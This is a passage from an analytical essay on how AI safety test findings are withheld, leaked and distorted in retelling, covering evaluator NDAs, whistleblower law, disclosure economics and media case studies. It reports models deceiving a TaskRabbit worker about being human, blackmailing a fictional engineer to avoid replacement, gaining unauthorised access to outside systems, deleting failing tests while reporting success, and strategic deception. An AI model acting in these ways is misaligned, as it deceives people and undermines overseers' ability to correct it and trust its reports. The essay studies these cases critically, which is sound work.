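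Within days, METR backed the central point on the record, even though it had future access to lose. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR did not confirm the other complaints, and "relatively short" is vaguer than "days".

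In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints from unnamed testers, who said they got days where they once got weeks and shared a single connection to the model with other testers, with a cap on use. This does not fit neatly with the earlier account, in which months had already become days by April 2025. The sources were most likely describing different things, since OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 covered its whole testing effort and an outside evaluator only ever got part of such a period. The figures that developers and evaluators have given publicly, from under a week to about three weeks, fit the Axios account better.

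Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios on the record that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He could say this more easily after leaving METR. Current evaluators have a strong reason to complain anonymously or not at all.

### Hints about unreleased models, and what followed

In January 2025, Axios reported that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were both "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress, as BGR recounts. Rumours spread on X that the company had secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most mental work. Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning at OpenAI, complained of "lots of vague AI hype", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the rumour: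 "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). He also hinted at what was coming by promising some "very cool stuff".

OpenAI released o3 in April. The newsletter writer thezvi thought the upgrade was a big deal, but in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* he described a "modestly more intelligent model" that was much better at using tools. That description makes the excitement understandable and the AGI rumour wrong. It is impossible to tell whether "spooked" was wrong too, because nobody knows which model or result the employees had seen.

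A rumour in late summer 2026 also overstated the result behind it. OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. It began its own attempt on 1 September and later realised the rumour was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*. The pair then published a result about the Euler equations, which describe idealised fluids. It was an important step towards solving a prize problem, but it did not solve one.

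The next day, OpenAI announced a solution to that prize problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster alleged that the company had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denied using their work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The rumour was false when it spread, but it led a company to put a powerful model to work within days.

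Specific claims were easier to check. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print, and the executive deleted his post. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that Bloom helped verify a genuine result from an unreleased OpenAI model in May 2026.

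In February 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist said an unreleased model had probably solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of unpublished research questions. The company soon withdrew one answer, leaving the five in the title of Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026). By August OpenAI was releasing machine-checked proofs with such claims, as *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) describes. An unreleased model can stay secret while outsiders check what it produced. But mathematics suits this unusually well, because publishing a proof harms nobody, whereas publishing a working cyberattack as evidence of a model's ability would be reckless.

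### Why nobody can refute a hint

Bloom could refute the October claim because it named ten problems, whereas the "spooked" hint specifies no model, test or level of ability. If the next release disappoints, a believer can reply that the employee meant a later one, or that the company withheld the frightening version. If the release impresses, the hint seems correct. The employee could clear this up briefly, but an NDA forbids it, so even an honest insider who regrets the remark may be unable to correct it.

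Readers can still ask how often insiders make such remarks when nothing special follows. Suppose staff post excitedly before 80% of dramatic releases and 60% of ordinary ones. A reader who gave the next release a 10% chance of being dramatic should raise that only to about 13% after seeing an excited post. Employees often own shares and usually admire their own work, so they probably post excitedly before a high percentage of ordinary releases.

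Some remarks look like hints only in hindsight. At a security conference in early March 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described finding 22 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, with Claude's help. He thought Claude was already better than he was at such work and would soon surpass every human researcher, according to the notes of an attendee, wkandek (2026). Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) makes clear that his demonstration used Claude Opus 4.6, which anybody could buy, although the leak of the Mythos drafts three weeks later can make it seem that he was describing Mythos. He may have known about the new model, but he could have made his prediction without secret knowledge.

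Readers can mistake evaluators' general remarks about risk for hints about confidential findings. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026 that a clever model with bad aims would do harm "during training or internal evals already", before any release. Axios had just reported that during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this news was enough to prompt his remark. But because Apollo tests unreleased models, a reader might suspect he had seen such harm himself.

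### Why silence looks like a signal

People also draw conclusions from what insiders stop saying. An evaluator who comments on every new model and then declines to discuss one has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. METR has a rule against denying that it had access to a model, which is meant to prevent this inference.

Listeners often take a tester's silence as a sign of bad news, reasoning that a tester with reassuring results would want to share them. That reasoning would be sound if testers could choose whether to speak, but an NDA that covers every result keeps them silent whether the results are dull or frightening, so their silence is not evidence about the model.

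Many contracts allow evaluators to publish with the developer's permission, and a developer has more reason to approve good news. Under such a contract, continued silence is weak evidence of an unwelcome finding. The evidence is weak because silence has many other possible explanations, such as a slow legal department, an unfinished test, or an evaluator that never had access to the model.

### What whistleblower law protects

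An insider who finds something serious may have a safer option than a leak or a hint. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report dangers to the authorities. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents the reports the law covers, so an NDA cannot lawfully stop those reports.

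The protection has two levels, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even when nobody has broken a law. It is unclear how many people are in this second group, but on a broad reading it could include everyone who works on information security.

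Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and arises in one of a few listed ways. Cyberattacks count if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, but not if a person directs them. In the leaked Mythos draft, Anthropic worried that attackers would use such models to exploit flaws faster than defenders could cope. That risk therefore falls largely outside the definition.

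SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among those left out. This gap is serious because these people are often the ones who discover the danger. OpenAI's researcher terms make an exception for disclosures required by law, but it would not help them either, because a whistleblower's report is voluntary. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, and covers contractors and substantial dangers to public health or safety.

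Large developers must also give the relevant employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on what the company is doing, and report to the board every quarter. If a company retaliates anyway, the state can fine it up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop.

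None of this gives the public a right to hear the finding. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it does not protect an employee who gives the same pages to a newspaper. The attorney general must refer calls made to the state's whistleblower hotline to the appropriate authority, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. From 2027 the attorney general must also produce an annual report on covered employees' disclosures, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information, so readers are unlikely to learn what any one employee found.

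## Which findings get out

Developers, evaluators, officials and leakers all choose which findings to pass on. If the findings that reach the public are not typical, this selection effect gives readers a false picture even when every published number is correct. Economists studying salesmen and company managers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. The theory helps explain when a missing test result should worry people.

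### Why silence ought to give bad news away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published the basic argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who knows some facts about his product and can report them, keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer, and noted that his proof was essentially the same as Grossman's.

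Suppose every developer tests its model and gets a safety score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, and higher is safer. At first, only developers that score above 0.8 publish. Readers conclude that a silent developer scored somewhere between 0 and 0.8, so they assume 0.4 on average. A developer that scored 0.7 now seems less safe than it is, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 0.4. Readers then assume 0.2 for the rest, and developers between 0.2 and 0.4 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

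The argument depends on several assumptions:

- developers cannot publish a false score;
- publishing costs nothing;
- every developer wants readers to think its score is high;
- readers notice silence and assume the worst;
- readers know that the developer has a score.

Milgrom acknowledged that the last assumption was extreme, since it in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a way to study a salesman who can hide how much he knows, but did not pursue it.

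### When readers cannot tell whether a finding exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price but not change the company's future earnings. He argued that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

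The same can happen with safety scores. Suppose a developer holds a result with probability p and cannot prove it when it holds none. It publishes only if its score is above a threshold t. A silent developer may have no result, which has probability 1 − p, and its model would then score 0.5 on average. Or it may hold a result below t, which has probability p × t, and that result averages t/2. Readers who weigh up the two possibilities arrive at this estimate:

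estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer that scored exactly t must do equally well by publishing or keeping quiet. If silence earned it a better estimate than t, it would keep quiet, and if silence earned it a worse one, developers just below t would publish too. The estimate after silence must therefore equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

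p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

When p = 0.5, t is about 0.41, so developers withhold about 41% of the results they have. The published results average 0.71, although the true average is 0.5. The table shows how these figures change with p.

| Chance that a developer holds a result (p) | Threshold, and share of results withheld (t) | Average published score | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
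|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 90% |

When few developers test their models, readers can infer very little from a developer's silence, and developers can safely hide almost half of their results. Developers hide much less when nearly all of them test, but one that stays silent is then probably hiding something.

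Careful readers get the overall average right even at p = 0.5, because they assume a score of only 0.41 for developers who publish none. But they have to assign the same 0.41 to an ordinary untested model and to a tested one that scored 0.02. Readers who look only at the published scores will think models are much safer than they are.

Kevin Smith of Stanford University gives the general version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. There is always exactly one threshold score above which developers publish, and it is below the average, so they publish some mildly disappointing results as well as the good ones.

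### Announcing a test before its result

If readers know that a developer has run a test, p is 1 and Milgrom's argument applies again. Readers would infer a bad result from silence, so the developer may as well publish it. Developers with no result also gain, because readers stop marking them down from 0.5 to 0.41. An announcement of a test would only need to name the model, the test, the evaluator and the starting date, so it would reveal little confidential information beyond the model's existence. Medicine has registers of clinical trials for much the same reason.

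AI developers and evaluators mostly stop readers from working out who holds a result. OpenAI's confidential contract terms have this effect, as does METR's rule against denying that it has access to a model.

Announcements help only if they come before the results, since otherwise developers would announce just the tests that went well. A developer that expects an embarrassing result may also decide not to run a test it would have to announce. A register would therefore work best alongside a duty to test.

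Companies could promise both in their safety frameworks, but the existing promises are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development. The scores measure written promises, not how many tests each company publishes.

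Penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, the seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or when he is more likely to get caught. A probable reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses no estimate. This effect matters for lawsuits by customers, but much less for penalties sought by California's attorney general, which do not compensate the people who relied on the developer.

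### When only the worst results leak

Now suppose p is still 0.5 and t is still 0.41, but every result below 0.05 leaks because people will risk their jobs only to reveal a shocking result. Out of 1,000 developers, 500 hold results. Of these, 293 publish scores above 0.41, and 25 have their scores leaked. The public sees these good and very bad results but not the other 182, which fall between 0.05 and 0.41.

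Readers who learn of the leaks can correctly conclude that developers have been hiding bad results. But if they take the leaked scores as typical of what developers hide, they will assume an average of about 0.03, when the results still hidden average 0.23. Readers who dismiss the leaks as exceptions will go on believing the published average of 0.71, and both groups can cite genuine documents to support their view.

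Leaks do little to correct the overall picture either. Adding the 25 leaked scores to the published ones lowers the average only from 0.71 to 0.65. Leaks might even make developers slightly more secretive. If everyone knows that the worst results leak, silence without a leak looks a little less suspicious, and the threshold rises to about 0.43.

People usually leak a draft, a complaint or a hint rather than a score. Their aims also differ. A tester who wants stricter rules has a reason to pass on an alarming result, and an employee who owns shares has a reason to hint at an impressive one.

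### Danger can be good for business

Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer to think well of his product, and the two agree on what makes a product good. With AI, the same finding can be bad news for one audience and good news for another. The Future of Life Institute recounts Anthropic's report that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. An official might see that result as a threat, a bank's security team as a reason to buy access, and an investor as proof that Anthropic is ahead.

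The warning can still be sincere. The owners of the faulty software needed to hear it, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access. But the incentive probably affects which dangers developers describe at length. Exceptional skill at hacking makes a model valuable as well as dangerous. A developer gains much less by publicising that its model deletes failing tests and reports success, because that is just a fault.

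Developers have the least reason to publish middling results, which neither reassure officials nor impress customers. A developer that publicises only reassuring and frightening results leaves the same gap in the middle as the leaks in the example. Since the order against Fable 5, however, developers have had more reason to be careful about advertising frightening abilities, because they now risk losing the product by doing so.

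Developers also choose which of many tests to emphasise. System cards can contain dozens of results, and most readers will remember only a few. Milgrom studied this too, and showed that if a buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, the salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. If an average model takes ten unrelated tests, each scored from 0 to 1, its three best scores will average about 0.82. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were ten tests.

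Even so, developers sometimes publish bad news. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Company managers also disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candour, fear lawsuits, or care about the company's long-term prospects. All of these motives could apply to Anthropic, which must also have known that the owners of those systems might make the access public first.

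### When publishing does harm

Publishing can also harm the developer, which breaks another of Milgrom's assumptions. In Smith's account of this case, every disclosure lowers the developer's payoff by a fixed amount c. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a developer at the threshold T gets the same payoff from publishing (T − c) as from keeping quiet (T/2), so T = 2c. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 from its score, it withholds every score below 0.2. Announcing tests in advance would not solve this, because the developer withholds these scores even when readers know the results exist.

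The assumption that disclosure has a fixed cost fits trade secrets fairly well, but it fits hazardous findings badly, because publishing a more serious finding can do more harm. A test showing that a model gives real help with a dangerous virus is one of the worst results a developer could get and one of the hardest to publish safely. A responsible developer and one protecting its sales may both withhold it.

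A developer that withholds details of a finding can partly show that it is doing so for public safety by publishing the result without the method. "The model raised novices' success rate above our limit" would help an attacker very little, whereas the prompts and transcripts could help a lot. An evaluator can then add a statement about the redactions. A developer that withholds even the result has a weaker claim to be protecting the public, though for some government tests the result alone may be sensitive.

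### What evaluators prefer to report

Evaluators need developers to invite them back, and this affected what METR included in its report on four companies. A developer can also affect which findings get out earlier, when it picks its evaluator. If it picks one with weak tests, it has no need to suppress anything, because the evaluator will honestly report that it found little. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

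An evaluator that never finds anything will start to look useless. The finding that suits both sides best is probably a real fault that the developer has already fixed, because it lets the evaluator show skill and the developer show diligence. I therefore expect published reports to contain too many fixed faults and too few that nobody knows how to fix. No one has published the data needed to check this.

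### What researchers have counted

Measuring the selection effect directly would require a list of all the tests that developers and evaluators ran, including the unpublished ones. No such list is public, so researchers have had to count what they can see. Even CAISI's total for its own evaluations combines unreleased models with models already on sale.

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that three of seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) sounds more positive, stating that most frontier developers publicly document their safety tests, including those for chemical and biological misuse. Both can be true, because a developer can document a test without testing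 very much. The paper examined three reports from the same three companies, chosen because they were among the most detailed, so it cannot show what a typical developer leaves out.

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was comparing nine developers. It gave the evidence to seven experts, who graded the areas they knew best. For risk assessment, which includes internal and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F may mean that a developer ran no serious tests or that it published none, which is the uncertainty Dye described.

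Four of the nine developers did not answer the institute's questionnaire, including xAI, which had answered every earlier one. A developer with very little testing to report gains nothing by admitting it, and customers who want a cheap model may never look at the grades. This may explain why the four did not answer, although Milgrom's argument would lead us to expect answers, since readers can see who did not respond and the companies know something about their own testing.

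Developers report results on ordinary abilities much more consistently than results on safety. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 39 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. It does not give the total number of releases, so the reporting rate cannot be calculated from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for reported results from seven well-known models on nine ability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and related concerns. Developers had reported more than half of the 63 possible ability results, but only five of the 63 possible safety results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

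That comparison exaggerates the secrecy because the table does not count developers' own safety tests, which they often use. Readers still cannot compare models that were given different tests. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on a separate index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from a change in the companies covered, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored only nine companies in both years.

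The largest count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social effects such as bias, privacy and pollution, but not dangerous abilities. It examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

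Some of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so an outsider who had measured nothing would rarely appear in the data, while a developer that had measured nothing got a zero. The fall in developers' reporting over time is more informative, because it compares developers with their own earlier reporting. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

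Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their answers suggest the gaps have different causes. Good ways to measure privacy and data labellers' working conditions are scarce, so many developers probably have no results to hide. By contrast, developers used to report environmental costs and then largely stopped. One interviewee explained that the subject had become touchy and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation.

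## How findings change as they are retold

Most people hear a finding from someone who is repeating someone else. An evaluator reports to the developer, the developer summarises the test in a system card, a reporter summarises the card, an editor writes a headline, and a columnist or politician repeats the headline from memory. Each of them has to shorten what they received, and they tend to make the same few errors. They leave out the test conditions or the baseline, attribute a result to the wrong version of a model, describe something a model did in a made-up scenario as a real event, or misstate what a number counts.

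### The CAPTCHA test

The best-known early example dates from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and acquire money and computing power without help.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one of the tests in a few lines. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asks whether the sender is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and "the human then provides the results".

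The lie was real, and nobody had told the model to tell it. But the testers' own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much help the model had:

- The prompt stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was "to hire a human" to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown.
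- A researcher worked the browser, typing and clicking as the model directed, and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.
- When the model met a CAPTCHA at the login page, it planned to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.
- By the time the model went to submit the worker's last answer, the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher ended the test there.

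The system card left out all of this, so reporters in March 2023 could not have included it. The card did contain two caveats they could have reported. OpenAI warned that its examples were "cherry picked", and ARC had found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

Joseph Cox, writing in Vice, stayed close to the card's wording. The Telegraph's headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 498*, was "ChatGPT posed as blind person to pass online anti-bot test", although the model never got through the login. Futurism called the episode "a terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control", although a human was doing the clicking for the model. The Spectator Australia added a motive, writing that the chatbot lied "to protect itself".

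Futurism also made a mistake in the other direction that made the model's lie seem much less interesting than it was. It reported that the model "was prompted" not to reveal that it was a robot, which presented the model's own reasoning as an instruction from the testers.

Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* later repeated the story, telling readers that the model "was able to hire a human through TaskRabbit" and then lied about it. The essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes this passage and asks how a system that is defeated by CAPTCHAs could get through an online payment system. The researchers had given the model an account, a payment card and a person to carry out its actions.

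By September 2024 the test was being used to argue for a law. In *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*, an essay first printed in the New York Times, Harari (2024) asked whether GPT-4 could "manipulate a human in order to achieve its goal" and answered that it "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit and contacted a human worker". He mentioned that the experimenters had asked the model to reason out loud, but left out the instruction to hire someone, the hint and the expired puzzle.

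The omissions do not weaken his proposal much. A ban on bots that pose as people requires only that a model can deceive someone about being human, and the test supports that. The test does not support what his readers probably came to believe, that the program works out for itself that it needs a human accomplice and goes looking for one.

### Blackmail at a company that did not exist

OpenAI left the conditions of the CAPTCHA test out of its own document. Anthropic published most of the conditions of its blackmail test in May 2025, but later accounts omitted many of them.

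The Claude Opus 4 system card, in a passage Willison quotes at length, describes a scenario in which the model acts as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails imply that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The model is instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when it read in the emails that its replacement shared its values and was more capable, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of the scenario. Quartz quoted a further condition, that Anthropic had designed the scenario "to allow the model no other options to increase its odds of survival". Anthropic reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

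The 84% therefore measures how often this model chooses blackmail when its only alternative is to accept replacement, not how often it would blackmail an ordinary user.

The headlines kept less and less of this. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was accurate, because the test measured an ability. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* implied that the threat of removal was enough, although the article mentioned the forced choice. Fortune (2025) also explained in its text that the scenario left "only two real options". PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and then told readers that the figure "requires context". The Decoder's headline, "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", reads as if this had happened to a real person, but the engineer was fictional. Ynet's *Claude Opus 4 AI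 tried to blackmail its creators* replaced the engineer with Anthropic's staff.

Lack of space does not fully explain this, because "AI tries blackmail in test that left it few options" is about as long as the BBC's headline.

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from two true statements placed together. Anthropic released Opus 4 under safeguards it called Level 3, which were stricter than those for any earlier model. Axios explained that this rating was largely about the risk of the model helping people make nuclear and biological weapons, and then turned to the blackmail. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the blackmail had led to the rating.

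Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, then retold the finding in a political argument. In June 2025 he wrote a New York Times essay against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. He opened by asking readers to imagine that a bot had found evidence of their affair in their emails and was threatening to expose them. He then said the scenario was not fiction, because Anthropic's latest model had proved capable of such behaviour. The model did behave this way, but in a test where the company, the emails and the affair were invented. Readers might have been less impressed if they had known that Anthropic had also closed off the model's other options.

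Tests can also be recorded as harm. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm caused by AI systems, lists the CAPTCHA test as an incident that allegedly "harmed OpenAI and TaskRabbit worker". That entry is defensible because the model did deceive a real person, though the worker was paid and tipped 10%. But anyone who counts the entries to measure harm from AI will count a supervised experiment alongside real frauds.

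### What the result is compared with

Most reports on Opus 4 also didn't mention how other models behaved. The BBC was an exception, quoting a safety researcher who had written, "We see blackmail across all frontier models".

A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These results make Anthropic's model look less unusual and the problem look bigger. Someone who read only the May headlines might have chosen a rival over Claude, which would not have avoided the problem. Dropping a baseline is usually seen as a way to exaggerate a finding, but here it also hid the more worrying part, that other developers' models behaved similarly.

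Retold findings sometimes have no baseline, or the wrong one. Value the Markets' *Recent Changes to AI Model Oversight*, a note for investors, credits Claude Mythos with "an extraordinary ability" to find thousands of overlooked flaws, but compares it with nothing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations with the 2025 level, and reports that it was 142% higher in April 2026 and 262% higher in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so there was much more searching than in 2025. Isolating the model's contribution would require a comparison with an older model given the same budget, and nobody has published one on that scale.

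The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had reportedly searched it with several older AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. One project is weak evidence about others, but this result suggests that part of the surge in flaws found came from people looking harder.

### The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

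In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI stated the baseline, the computing budget and how its simulated networks were easier than real ones. It called the model simply "Claude Mythos Preview".

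AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that on the hardest of AISI's separate hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The Decoder's headline was that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* concluded more broadly that Mythos "may be less of a singular leap" than a sign of general progress. Others went further and argued that Anthropic had presumably been exaggerating when it called Mythos too dangerous to release, because GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking and had been launched without a catastrophe.

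But AISI had tested an early checkpoint. Anthropic's partners were using a later one, which Epoch AI calls the April version. When AISI got access to a newer checkpoint, it published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Version tested | The Last Ones, completed | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
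| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

People who said the two models were equally good at hacking had read the evidence correctly, because the early version of Anthropic's model was very close to GPT-5.5, as Epoch AI explains. Their mistake was to apply that result to the version Anthropic had given its partners. Even a careful reporter could hardly have avoided this, because AISI's first post did not mention that there was more than one version.

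The new scores also call for caution. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts at The Last Ones succeeded. Chance would favour the newer one by 6 to 3 or more about 18% of the time. The same calculation applies to the comparison with GPT-5.5. Cooling Tower adds some evidence, since no other model had ever completed it, but harder tests that appeared later provide stronger evidence. Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, meaning that both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a real difference to show. On newer, unsaturated tests, Epoch AI found the April version well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks.

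Published scores can vary even for the same model on the same kind of test. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level puzzles in AISI's April post and 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the headline gap between the two models.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported the new results and distinguished between the checkpoints, noting that the version Anthropic's partners had was the one that completed six attempts. Such a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the first story. On 11 June, Epoch AI still saw a need to explain why people believed the two models were level.

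Mixing up versions can also make a released model look worse than it is. Quartz made clear that Apollo Research had found a great deal of strategic deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. PC Gamer's headline attributed the deception to Anthropic's "Claude AI" without naming a version. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card says that ARC did not test the final model, which had relevant improvements. ARC Evals later confirmed the improvement, finding that the launch version completed three more of its tasks than the early one. The three cases show that a result for one checkpoint can be too high or too low for the next, and readers cannot tell which.

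### How 40 completed evaluations became 40 published ones

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations. Edwards (2026) repeated this correctly the next day in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, written for readers who follow government contracts. CAISI had published only five of the evaluations.

In June, news broke that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, and writers looked for a number to show what the public was losing. Value the Markets kept the word "completed" but changed more than 40 evaluations to more than 40 models, although CAISI may have tested some models more than once. It also called the results a "public repository".

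*White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*, an entry on The Standing, a website that records government actions it considers abuses, completed the change. It states that CAISI had "already published more than 40 model evaluations", which is about eight times the actual number. The entry gives the Wall Street Journal as its main source and also lists NIST's own page and a cryptocurrency news site, so the error may have come from another retelling or started in the entry itself.

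A writer could easily make this error in good faith. Anyone reporting a halt to publication has to explain what was being published, and the only figure in circulation was the 40. A sentence combining the two would have sounded reasonable.

Before the halt, CAISI had published five reports, mostly on Chinese models, and had kept nearly all of its work private for well over a year. The incorrect figure of 40 published reports makes CAISI look like an open institution that the White House suddenly silenced. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argued for publication without using the inflated count. Critics who rely on it give officials an easy way to dismiss an otherwise reasonable complaint.

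### An experiment with chains of people

These examples are all retellings that somebody noticed, and people notice bad retellings more than good ones. Experiments give a better idea of what usually happens.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial ingredient in soaps and toothpaste, and then talked about it with the second person. The second talked about it with the third, and so on to the tenth.

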